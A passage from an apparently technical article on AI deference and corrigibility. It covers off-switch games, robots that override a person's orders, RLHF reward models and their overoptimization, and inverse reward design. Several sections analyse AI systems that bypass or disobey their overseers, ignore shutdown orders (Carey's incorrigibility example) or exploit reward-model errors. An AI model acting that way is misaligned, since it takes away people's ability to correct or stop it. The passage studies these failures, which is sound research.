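Always waiting is still optimal if the assistant knows nothing relevant that the person does not know, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. In the file example, an assistant that reports the type of code lets her approve exactly the two good combinations. Always waiting is then worth 2, more than the 1.75 from bypassing her. A partial report is less dependable, because in some games letting the assistant tell the person slightly more makes it wait less.

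The policies in these results maximise the person's payoff, but bypassing her can still be a problem. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff in the model may leave out part of what she cares about. If it does, a policy that bypasses her takes away her chance to object on those grounds.

### Ranking deference above the task

In all of these variants, the agent defers because of what it believes about *U* and the person's judgement. Carey objected to this soon after the off-switch paper appeared. *New paper*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute post about Carey's reply, argues that researchers should look for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, such a system would need only one small, verified module to work correctly, whereas the off-switch result depends on an entire prior distribution or reward function being right.

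Nayebi's proposal in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes deference independent of the agent's uncertainty. The agent has five separate utilities, ranked in this order: deferring to the person, keeping the off-switch reachable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Weights enforce the ranking and are spaced widely enough that the four lower utilities together cannot outweigh deference. In a version with only deference and the task, waiting earns +*A* on deference, and acting alone or switching off earns −*A*. Task payoffs lie between −20 and 20, so two options can differ by at most 40 on the task. Waiting scores 2*A* more than either alternative on deference, so any *A* above 20 makes the agent wait, whatever it believes about *U*.

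The ranked agent waits even when it is certain, when the person often errs, and when it has private information, which are the conditions under which the ordinary off-switch game stops producing deference. In the file example, it would wait with both kinds of code. Waiting silently would reduce the payoff from 1.75 to 1, but Nayebi's version of the game lets the assistant send messages, and a truthful report of the code type would raise the payoff to 2.

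The drawback is that the agent cannot tell which questions are worth asking. Suppose asking lowers utility by 2. The ranked agent asks when the action is good with probability 0.7 and the answer is worth 6, but it also asks at probability 0.95, where the answer is worth 1, and at certainty, where the answer is worth nothing. It behaves like Freedman and Gleave's household robot, which asks about every mug. The ranking also doesn't make up for a careless person, because Nayebi's guarantee that the agent does no net harm assumes that she switches it off whenever she expects its action to do worse than shutdown.

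Nayebi extends the result to agents that act over many steps and learn the five utilities imperfectly, but the extension covers only agents that discount future rewards steeply. It assumes that three safety margins, calculated from the weights, each exceed 2*W*γ/(1 − γ). Here *W* is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest possible contribution from the task, and γ is the discount factor, the value of a reward one step away relative to the same reward now. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and *W* is more than four times that weight, so the assumption can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent that plans ahead to any useful extent has a γ close to 1, so the multi-step theorem does not apply to it. Wider gaps between the weights would not help, because they also increase *W*.

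The later paper by Benavoli and colleagues uses a ranking only for instructions to shut down, which take absolute priority over the task, as if their utility were infinitely larger. On everything else, the robot defers when it is uncertain what the person wants. Such a robot would not have to ask about every mug, and it would still shut down on request once it was certain of her preferences. But it has to learn from preference data that the same person wants it to shut down when she says so and to carry on when she does not, which Benavoli and colleagues consider simple to state but hard to learn.

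Training could also produce deference without either a ranking or a belief about the person's values. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, an AI chooses between acting alone and asking. Its incentive to ask comes from the rewards it has learned to expect in each situation.

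## A robot that takes orders and acts on its best estimate

In the off-switch game, a certainty-equivalent agent had no reason to wait for the person's decision, but the same kind of agent can be very obedient if it receives her orders without having to wait. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives one order at every step. The robot uses each order to update its estimate of the person's preferences, then takes the action that is best under the new estimate, even if she ordered a different one.

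The person and the robot share a reward, which is a weighted sum of each action's features, such as how quiet and how central a hotel is. Only the person knows the weights, θ. She is "noisily rational", like the error-prone person in the off-switch game. The probability that she orders an action worth *R* is proportional to exp(*R*/β), so a larger β again means more mistakes.

In this model, obedience is the probability that the robot takes the action the person ordered. The autonomy advantage is the expected reward from the robot's action minus the expected reward from the ordered one. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so it can improve on the person's orders only by sometimes disobeying.

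Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot acts on the posterior mean, the average of θ under the robot's belief after all the orders so far. This makes it a certainty-equivalent controller. It is optimal here because the reward is linear in the weights and the robot's actions have no dual effect, since they influence neither the next situation nor the next order.

On average, this robot does at least as well as it would by always obeying the person. It obeys every order if and only if she is perfectly rational. Each order from a rational person rules out every θ for which another action would have been better, so the ordered action is also best at the average of the remaining values of θ. A certainty-equivalent agent can therefore defer every time, which refutes the claim that it never does.

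### An order obeyed and an order overridden

Suppose a robot books a hotel for the same person on several trips. One hotel is quiet, with features (1, 0), and the other is central, with features (0, 1). Her weights are either (3, 1), which makes the quiet hotel worth 3 to her and the central one 1, or (1, 3), which reverses those values. The robot starts with even odds between the two sets of weights. With β = 2, she orders the hotel she prefers 73 percent of the time, so each order for the quiet hotel multiplies the odds that she prefers quiet by about 2.7, and each order for the central one divides them by the same factor.

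| Trip | Her order | Probability that she prefers quiet | Average weights | Robot books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quiet | 73% | (2.46, 1.54) | Quiet |
| 2 | Quiet | 88% | (2.76, 1.24) | Quiet |
| 3 | Central | 73% | (2.46, 1.54) | Quiet |

On the first trip her order determines the booking, since the robot would have booked the central hotel if she had ordered it. On the third trip the robot books the quiet hotel whatever she orders. Her order would still have matched the booking 68 percent of the time, and the obedience measure counts every match. So a robot can score well on obedience when it no longer defers at all.

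The robot's choice depends on the hotels' features as well as on the number of orders she has given. Suppose the central hotel on the third trip is twice as central, with features (0, 2), and she orders it. The probability that she prefers quiet falls to 75 percent, and the average weights are (2.50, 1.50). The quiet hotel is then worth 2.50 and the central one 3.00, so the robot obeys. A robot that kept only the more probable weights, (3, 1), would value the quiet hotel at 3 and the central one at 2, and would override her. The posterior mean is also a single estimate, but it takes account of the 25 percent chance that she cares mostly about location.

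In the original example, she can get her way by repeating her order. A second order for the central hotel brings the odds back to even, and if ties go to her, the robot obeys. But after ten orders for the quiet hotel, she would have to order the central one ten times. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that refuses an order should give its reasons and, in many cases, let the user overrule it. For example, they would let the user overrule it when the danger is only to the user, but not when other people nearby are in danger. Milli and colleagues' robot gives no reasons, and its user can overrule it only by supplying more evidence.

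### Why obedience starts high and falls

Calculating a posterior mean can take a great deal of computation in a complex environment. A robot can compute less by using maximum likelihood, picking the weights under which her orders so far would have been most probable. This robot has no prior belief and keeps no record of its uncertainty. Milli and colleagues prove that if any robot that acts on an estimate of θ would obey the first order, this one will too.

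At the first step, the maximum-likelihood robot, which keeps no record of its uncertainty, is at least as obedient as the optimal robot, which uses the posterior mean. A single order is most probable under weights that make the ordered action look far better than the rest, and the maximum-likelihood robot has no prior to pull its estimate away from those weights. The optimal robot may have a prior strong enough to outweigh one order. The proof needs a cap on the size of the weights, because larger weights always make the order more probable.

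The robot will not obey an order that no weights could justify. Suppose the options are coffee with no milk or sugar, with one measure of each, or with two of each. A weighted sum of milk and sugar can favor either extreme but can never make the middle option strictly better than both. The robot would therefore never give one of each to a person who prefers it, however often she asked.

As orders accumulate, the estimate approaches the true weights and the robot gets better at recognizing her mistakes. Its obedience then falls towards the share of her orders that are optimal. Milli and colleagues simulated this with 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2, drawing the weights and features at random. Over 100 steps, the maximum-likelihood robot earned more than a blindly obedient one, and its advantage rose towards the maximum possible as its obedience fell. They also varied β from 1 to 10. With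 less rational people, the advantage took longer to appear because their orders were weaker evidence, but it eventually grew larger because they made more mistakes for the robot to correct.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* treats this decline as an obstacle to the idea of keeping an AI correctable by making it uncertain about its goals. An AI that has learned all it can from observing people has no further reason to let them overrule it. This benefits people if the AI's model is right, but if the model is wrong, the AI may stop obeying them just when they need to correct it.

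### When the robot's model is wrong

The maximum-likelihood robot acts the same way even if it misjudges how rational the person is. Her orders depend only on θ/β, so a wrong β scales every estimated weight by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The posterior-mean robot may act differently, because β determines how much an order counts against the prior. Suppose the hotel robot starts out 80 percent sure that she prefers quiet, and she orders the central hotel. The maximum-likelihood robot obeys whether it assumes β = 1 or β = 2. If the posterior-mean robot assumes β = 2, its probability that she prefers quiet falls to 60 percent and it overrides her. If it assumes β = 1, the probability falls to 35 percent and it obeys.

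This tolerance covers only the amount of noise. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) confirms that the noisily rational model is robust to any error in β, but proves that it is not robust to any error in the discount factor, which sets how much the person values later rewards. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people who make systematic mistakes and found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see a better one further off. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational infers that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

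People may also choose actions to teach the robot. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) prove that mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher is never better than mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person. They also used data from 60 people who crossed grids of safe and dangerous tiles, some knowing that a learner would see their route. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the robot that assumed no teaching did slightly better than one that assumed teaching, though the difference was not significant.

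Disobedience can be harmful when the robot is wrong about what the person cares about. Milli and colleagues varied the number of features in the robot's model from 1 to 20, when the true number was 10. Robots with extra features were more obedient than a robot with the correct model, and still did better than if they had always obeyed. Robots with missing features obeyed too little, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. If the person orders the central hotel because it has step-free access, and the robot's model has no feature for access, the robot will treat her order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

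Carey (2017) gives an extreme case in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe one is worth 1, with θ equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10 percent of cases, a programming error flips the sign of the θ term, so the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. That is either 2 or 54, both above 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever she orders, even if she orders it to shut down. When θ is 1, she loses 50. The robot's uncertainty about θ does not help, because no value of θ would make it obey.

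Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features that begins with a period of blind obedience. For each order in that period, the robot works out which action it would have chosen using a maximum-likelihood estimate based on that order alone. If the robot has the right features, this action should nearly always match the order. If the two often differ, the robot keeps obeying permanently. In simulations with ten trial orders, the test improved the results of robots that lacked features and did not hurt the others.

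The test works best when the robot is missing many features. A robot with only one feature ranks its ten actions along a line, and only the two at the ends can be best. Orders that have nothing to do with that feature fall on one of the ends a fifth of the time, so the robot soon fails the test. But when ten actions have nine or more random features, every action is the best under some set of weights. A robot that lacks one of the ten true features therefore always passes, even if the missing feature is the one the person cares about most.

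Carey describes how a robot can also pass wrongly if its model treats two different actions as the same, because it can then predict a person's orders perfectly and still take the wrong action afterwards. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes a more continuous check, in which a robot gives less weight to a person's input when none of its hypotheses explains it well.

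### Free orders and paid ones

In Milli and colleagues' setup, a robot that planned ahead would act exactly like the certainty-equivalent one, so we can't tell from its behavior there which kind it is. The two would act differently if the robot had to give something up to receive an order. Before the first trip in the hotel example, each hotel is worth 2 on average. One order raises the expected value of the booking to 2.46, so a robot that plans ahead would give up as much as 0.46 to receive it. The certainty-equivalent robot takes her weights to be (2, 2), so it uses information it is given but has no reason to seek any. As in the off-switch game, it would give up nothing to hear from her, or even to keep her able to send orders.

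Looking only one order ahead can also lead a robot to stop too soon. After one order for the quiet hotel, a second for the central one would only produce a tie, so a single further order is worth nothing for that booking. Two further orders are together worth 0.18, because two in a row for the central hotel would change the robot's choice. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) describe the same problem for an agent that sees its rewards only when it accepts a penalty for observing them. The penalty always lowers the immediate payoff, and one more observation rarely changes which option looks best, so an agent that values observations one at a time stops observing too early. They propose estimating how many observations it would take to change the agent's choice, then comparing the total penalty for those observations with the expected loss from committing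 now.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a language-model assistant that asks a question only if the expected improvement in its work exceeds the burden on the user. When users could easily correct its answers afterwards, it often calculated that asking first had no benefit. Easy correction brings the assistant close to the conditions in which Milli and colleagues' robot is optimal, because it gets the information without asking.

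Their robot also never has to consider how its actions affect what it will learn. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a person who is still finding out what she likes. In each round she requests one of several options, the robot provides that option or a different one, and she sees how good it is. The robot sees only her requests, but its choices determine what she discovers, and therefore what her later requests can reveal. Chan and colleagues prove that if she always requests the option that has looked best so far, and the robot always provides the one she has requested most often, the pair can settle permanently on an inferior option. The person and the robot then keep acting but, as in turn-off, learn nothing more.

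In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, a robot that correctly modeled one such learner raised her total reward by 2.13, while a robot that assumed she already knew her preferences lowered it by 3.95. Chan and colleagues also trained robots that, in each round, either picked an option themselves or let the person pick. These robots first tried the options evenly so that she could form an opinion, then let her choose, and finally picked the option she seemed to prefer. They deferred to her only in the middle phase, when her choices gave them useful information.

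## Language models trained on human preferences

Milli and colleagues' robot learned what a person wanted from the orders she gave while it worked. A language model does most of its learning about people's preferences before it is released, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard version, which has three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and fit a reward model, which scores answers, to their choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Developers ask people to compare answers because comparing them is much easier than writing an ideal one.

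### From comparisons to a policy

Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring *y*₁ to *y*₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))))

The same curve described the error-prone person in the off-switch game. A 1-point lead means that 73 percent of people will prefer the first answer, and a 3-point lead means that 95 percent will. Developers fit the reward model to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. Adding 10 to every score would not change the fit, because the predicted choices depend only on the differences between scores.

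Suppose 8 out of 10 people prefer the first of two answers, and the reward model can fit this pair independently of other data. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the first answer's lead in score over the second is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If 800 out of 1,000 people prefer the first answer, the estimate is also 1.39. Its standard error is about 0.8 in the first case and 0.08 in the second, but the reward model outputs the same scores in both. *RewardUQ* (2026) criticizes standard RLHF for relying on such point estimates, which leave out the uncertainty from limited data.

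In the last stage, the language model is a policy π, which gives each possible answer a probability. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has drifted from it. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the new policy gives. The coefficient τ sets the penalty for drifting. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the well-known solution, which multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the starting model gives our two answers equally often and τ is 1, the trained model gives the preferred one 80 percent of the time, whether 10 people or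 1,000 compared them.

### Why the drift penalty is not caution

The policy is certainty-equivalent because it treats the estimated reward as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find that most reward learning methods do the same. Many reward functions may fit the feedback equally well, and these methods pick one arbitrarily and optimize it as if it were correct.

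Keeping a full distribution over rewards would not change this by itself, because the expected reward depends only on the distribution's mean, as in the off-switch game. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) call this mean the "certainty-equivalent reward" in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The drift penalty's coefficient, τ, corresponds to *U*, the fixed penalty on inputs in the one-variable machine, and nothing in the objective corresponds to the variance, *v*. The drift penalty resembles caution because it keeps the policy close to a familiar default, but *U* shrank the certainty-equivalent input as well as the cautious one. Hahami and colleagues also distinguish the coefficient that limits drift from the one that sets how strongly a policy should respond to uncertain rewards.

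As a result, the penalty can be misdirected. Raising one answer's probability from 1 percent to 50 percent, while shrinking all the others in proportion, incurs a penalty of about 1.6τ, even if thousands of people have compared that answer with others and liked it. An answer the starting model already gives often incurs little penalty, even if nobody has rated it. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object to such penalties because they treat all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

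The penalty is still a rough substitute for caution. The answers that people compare usually come from the starting model or one close to it, so the reward model tends to be least reliable on answers unlike theirs. Developers with little data can also choose a larger τ, but then the developers, not the training algorithm, are responding to uncertainty, and the same τ applies to every answer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several answers to a prompt and judges each one relative to the group. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that GRPO, too, ignores how reliable each score is.

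### What happens when training goes too far

A policy can raise its score by exploiting errors in the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its preference labels and optimized policies against those. As a policy moved further from the starting model, its score from the reward model it was optimized against kept rising, while its gold-standard score rose at first and then fell.

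For reinforcement learning, their formula for the gain in gold reward is *d*(α − β log *d*), where *d* is the square root of the divergence and α and β depend on the reward model and its data. The gain peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and would return to zero at *e* times that value of *d*, or about 7.4 times the divergence. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization.

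Yu and colleagues found a similar decline when they checked answers against the correct ones instead of using a gold model. They tested best-of-*N* sampling, in which a language model writes *N* answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent when *N* reached 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent.

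How far a policy can safely drift depends on the amount of data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here *K* is the divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence cannot raise the limit. Collecting ten times as many comparisons moves that threshold by at most 2.3 nats.

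They tested the dependence on *M* with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gold reward achieved, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in *M*. But log *M* without the square root explained 99.0 percent, so for that model the experiment supports slow growth more firmly than the exact √(log *M*) formula.

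Their proof also helps to explain why certainty equivalence fails here although it was optimal for Milli and colleagues' robot. The reward model in the proof scores each answer by its average true reward given all the comparisons. For any policy based on the same data, the expected score then equals the expected true reward, so optimizing the score harder cannot make the policy worse on average. If the comparisons provide no information about an answer, it gets an average score. A neural network fitted by maximum likelihood may instead give an unfamiliar answer a very high score. The more answers a policy can search through, the more likely it is to find one of these mistakes. The failure therefore comes both from the particular estimate that RLHF uses and from acting on a single estimate.

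More comparisons will not fix every error in a reward model. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an early experiment on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player must climb a ladder to get a key. People preferred clips in which the player got closer to the key. From these choices, the reward model learned to assign value to the positions along the way, and the trained player stopped at the top of the ladder. Since the error came from how the model interpreted the choices, more choices of the same kind could have increased its confidence in the same mistake.

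### Adding caution with several reward models

One way to measure uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models, each with a different random starting point or different data, and see where they disagree. Suppose three reward models score two answers as follows.

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean − 0.2 × variance | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8, 1 | 6 | 1 | 2.2 | 2 |
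| B | 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | 4 |

A policy that maximizes the mean picks A. A policy that maximizes the lowest score picks B, because one of the models considers A very poor. Subtracting a multiple of the variance also favors B if the multiple is above 1/9. All three rules have been in use since at least 2024, and Hahami and colleagues derive them from a single formula:

−β log E[exp(−*r*/β)]

The average is over the scores in the ensemble. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so the variance multiplier of 0.2 in the table corresponds to β = 2.5. Answer A's scores are far from normal, and the full formula gives it 3.5 instead of 2.2, but B still scores higher, at 3.9. At β = 1, the variance rule would give A a score of −3.5, lower than any of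 the three models gave it.

Hahami and colleagues show that reversing both minus signs in the formula gives an optimistic version, in which uncertainty raises an answer's score, and that this version follows from a standard Bayesian formulation of the problem. So an agent that takes account of uncertainty isn't necessarily cautious. Similarly, changing the sign of ρ in Ritschel's control law turned a cautious controller into an active learner.

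Several recent methods apply the pessimistic version in other ways. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adapts it to a method without a separate reward model by taking the lowest score in an ensemble. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) replaces the maximum-likelihood reward with the worst one in a range of plausible rewards.

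Yu and colleagues tested a measure of uncertainty that takes less computation because it needs only one reward model. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are poor on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from the reward. On GSM8K, accuracy with 512 candidate answers rose from 71.5 to 81.1 percent, and the decline from peak accuracy shrank from 7.7 points to 1.5.

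But much of this improvement came from avoiding unusual answers, with little help from the reward model. A version that ignored the reward and picked the answer with the smallest prediction error scored 80.3 percent on GSM8K. Ignoring the reward worked best on BigBench-Hard, where this version scored 22.1 percent, twice the 11.0 percent of the version that combined reward and prediction error.

A policy can also be too cautious. Wang and colleagues trained policies to maximize their worst-case reward, and these reached a gold reward of at most 0.79. Two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, reached 1.20 and 1.27 without this precaution. Wang and colleagues therefore propose minimizing worst-case regret, where regret is how much better the policy could have done if it had known the true reward. This method reached 1.43. In the table, the worst-case regret is 2 for choosing A, if the third model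 is right, and 4 for choosing B, if the first is right. A policy that minimizes worst-case regret and must choose one answer therefore picks A.

An ensemble also can't detect errors that its members share. If all three models had learned the wrong thing from people's choices, as the *Montezuma's Revenge* model did, they would give similar wrong scores and the variance would be small. Even when the scores do differ, a cautious policy gives answer B rather than deferring to anyone.

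### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Developers could instead ask a person to compare A and B. Under the preference formula, the first two reward models each predict a 98 percent chance that the person will choose A, while the third predicts 12 percent, so her choice will be good evidence about which models are right. If the three are equally likely to be right, one comparison raises the expected reward from 6, the value of picking A without asking, to 6.54. This gain of 0.54 is repeated each time the policy uses what it learned. Comparing two answers that all three models rank the same way would raise the expected reward much less.

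Early systems that collected comparisons during training explored passively, according to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), because they relied on the randomness of the language model's own answers. Their learning was accidental, as a cautious controller's is.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, deliberately chose which answers to compare. For each prompt, a 9-billion-parameter language model wrote 16 answers. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to the reward model, predicted which answer a person would choose in every possible pair, and the system requested a comparison of the pair on which the networks' predictions varied most. For a question about the sentiment of a sentence, it requested a comparison of "positive" with "Neutral." rather than "Positive." with "Positive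 sentiment."

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this system matched one that had used 200,000 comparisons collected in advance. A larger reward model trained on human feedback made the choices in place of people. Part of the improvement also came from continually updating the policy and reward model, which helped even when the system picked pairs at random. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at one million comparisons, but this extrapolates well beyond the data.

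The system probes when it collects data but is certainty-equivalent when it trains the policy. The 100 networks only choose the comparisons, and the policy learns from a separate point estimate of the reward. The probing is also partly fixed, because the system chooses which comparison to request for each prompt but always requests exactly one, regardless of how much the result will matter later. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tests other rules for choosing pairs, and its two new rules also produced strong results with fewer comparisons.

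Disagreement is an imperfect guide to what is worth asking, because some disagreements make no difference to the best policy. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for a person and has time for only four steps. Both routes that might be best pass the cherry and miss the pear, so the robot only needs to ask how much she likes apples and corn. It can solve the task with two questions instead of the four it would need to learn all her tastes. After asking, it maximizes the mean of its estimated reward.

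Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, show that such an approach can work with few questions. Their agent explores its environment, asks a person whether selected actions are good or bad, and then plans with the estimated reward. The number of questions does not depend on how complex the environment is or how close to optimal the plan must be. The proof assumes that the person's answers are right more often than wrong by a fixed margin.

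### The limits of learning first and acting later

Most of these systems probe during training and then stop learning before they act for a user. Van Roy illustrates the danger with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The genie could have prevented the disaster by asking "are you really sure? even food?" A genie that had stopped learning the king's preferences would have had no reason to ask, because no reply could have changed its estimate of them.

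Assistance games are an alternative in which a single policy covers both learning and acting. According to *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*, a retrospective on Chan and colleagues' bandit study, they were a response to some of the problems with an earlier idea, which was to infer a reward function from a large record of human behavior and then train an AI to maximize it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that assistance games improve on RLHF because they account for the assistant's uncertainty about the user's goal and for the interaction between assistant and user. It cites Shah and colleagues' 2020 work among its sources for assistance games.

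Separating the two phases rules out some useful behavior. In the earlier example, the traveler gets 3 from the hotel she prefers and 1 from the other. If the assistant has no idea which she prefers, choosing at random gives an expected payoff of 2, while knowing her preference gives 3. Asking her lowers the payoff by 0.4. Both hotels have rooms on 30 percent of trips, and only one does on the rest.

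For a single trip, an assistant that must finish learning before it starts work can either ask in advance, which changes the average payoff by 0.3 × 1 − 0.4 = −0.1, or never ask. A single policy can check which hotels have rooms and ask only if both do, which adds 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18 on average. The question is the same, but it becomes worth asking only after the assistant has done part of the job. A single policy could also do tasks that don't depend on her preference, such as booking the flight, while it waits for her reply.

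The objection is weaker when developers keep collecting comparisons and retraining the model, as in Asghari and colleagues' system. The model's answers then influence what it learns, and people's judgments influence its later answers. A person who receives a bad answer today may improve the answers that other people get next month, but the training objective still gives the model no reason to ask questions in order to improve its estimate of the reward.

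### What the trained model may do anyway

A model trained in this way can still ask clarifying questions. Training searches for a program whose answers get high scores, and that program need not use the same reasoning as the search. People can compare a clarifying question with other answers, and if they prefer it to a guess, the reward model will score it highly and the policy will learn to ask.

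Suppose a user asks an assistant to open "the March report" and two reports are equally likely to be the right one. People give opening the right report 4 points, opening the wrong one −4, and asking which one the user meant 2. The reward model's input doesn't show which report this user has in mind, so it gives either guess the average score, 0. Ignoring the drift penalty, the best policy is to ask. If the conversation so far makes one report 90 percent likely, opening it scores 3.2 on average, so the best policy is to open it. The best policy switches from asking to opening the likelier report when that report's probability passes 75 percent.

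The trained model therefore responds to uncertainty about what the user means, although the reward model does not record how uncertain its scores are. If only ten people had compared questions with guesses, the score of 2 might be badly wrong, but the trained model would ask just as readily as if a million had. It can ask a user which report she wants without ever having a reason to check whether people like being asked.

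Conversely, a system that probes carefully during training may produce a model that never asks clarifying questions, if the people who compare the model's answers prefer a confident guess. Adding caution to training might even make a model ask less. Yu and colleagues' method lowers the scores of unusual answers, so it would probably penalize clarifying questions if they were rare among the answers used to train its second network.

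A model's habit of asking also does not show how it decides when to ask. One model might estimate how likely the user is to mean each report and ask when neither is likely enough. Another might ask whenever the request contains no exact file name. If every training request without a file name was also ambiguous, both models would earn the same reward and training could produce either. But if the folder contained only one March report and the user did not give its file name, the first model would open the report and the second would ask which one she meant.

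## Agents that avoid what they are unsure about

A cautious policy trained on several reward models picks an answer that none of them scores very badly, but it never consults anyone about whether its uncertainty is justified. Researchers have also built caution into agents that act over many steps. One such agent avoids anything its designer may have left out of the reward. Another hands control to a person or a trusted program when it expects to do poorly. Only the second agent defers to anyone, and unlike the first, it becomes less cautious with experience.

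### A written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who builds a robot to fetch a pot of gold. She expects dirt paths and grass, so her reward favors reaching the gold quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think about lava, so a robot that optimizes that reward as written may drive through it.

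Their remedy is to treat the reward that Alice wrote, called the proxy, as evidence about the reward she intended. The robot assumes that she had a training environment in mind, and that she was more likely to write a proxy if it led to behavior there that she would truly like. The true reward is again a weighted sum of features, in this case the number of cells of each terrain on a route. Write *w* for the true weights and φ for the average feature counts when the robot follows the proxy in training. Then

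P(proxy | *w*) = exp(*w*·φ/β)/*Z*(*w*)

As before, a larger β means more mistakes. *Z*(*w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy that Alice could have written. The robot multiplies the likelihood by the prior probability of *w* and rescales the result to get its belief about the true weights.

Suppose each step has a penalty of 1, and the training map has a 10-step route on dirt and a 6-step shortcut with four cells of grass. Alice's proxy sends the robot along the dirt. Before seeing the proxy, the robot thinks it equally likely that each cell of grass adds a penalty of 2 or 0.5 for Alice. In the first case the dirt route is better by 4, and in the second the shortcut is better by 2. If Alice were choosing between one proxy for each route, with β = 2, she would choose the dirt proxy 88 percent of the time in the first case and 27 percent in the second. Seeing that proxy therefore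 makes the robot 77 percent sure that each cell of grass adds 2.

Her proxy provides no such evidence about lava. No route on the training map crosses lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in both the exponential and *Z*(*w*). If the prior treats the weights as independent, reading the proxy doesn't change the robot's beliefs about the lava weight, whatever value the proxy gives it.

Calculating *Z*(*w*) exactly is usually impractical, because the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other treats the proxy as if Alice had demonstrated good behavior in training, and assumes more demonstrations the better she is at writing rewards.

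### Planning for the worst reward

This inference would make little difference to a robot that maximizes expected reward, because it acts on the average weights. In a 2021 podcast interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell pointed out that, as far as the robot knows, the strange terrain might be a magic carpet that carries it straight to the gold. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* therefore samples several sets of weights from its belief and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward across them. The lowest-score rule for reward-model ensembles works the same way.

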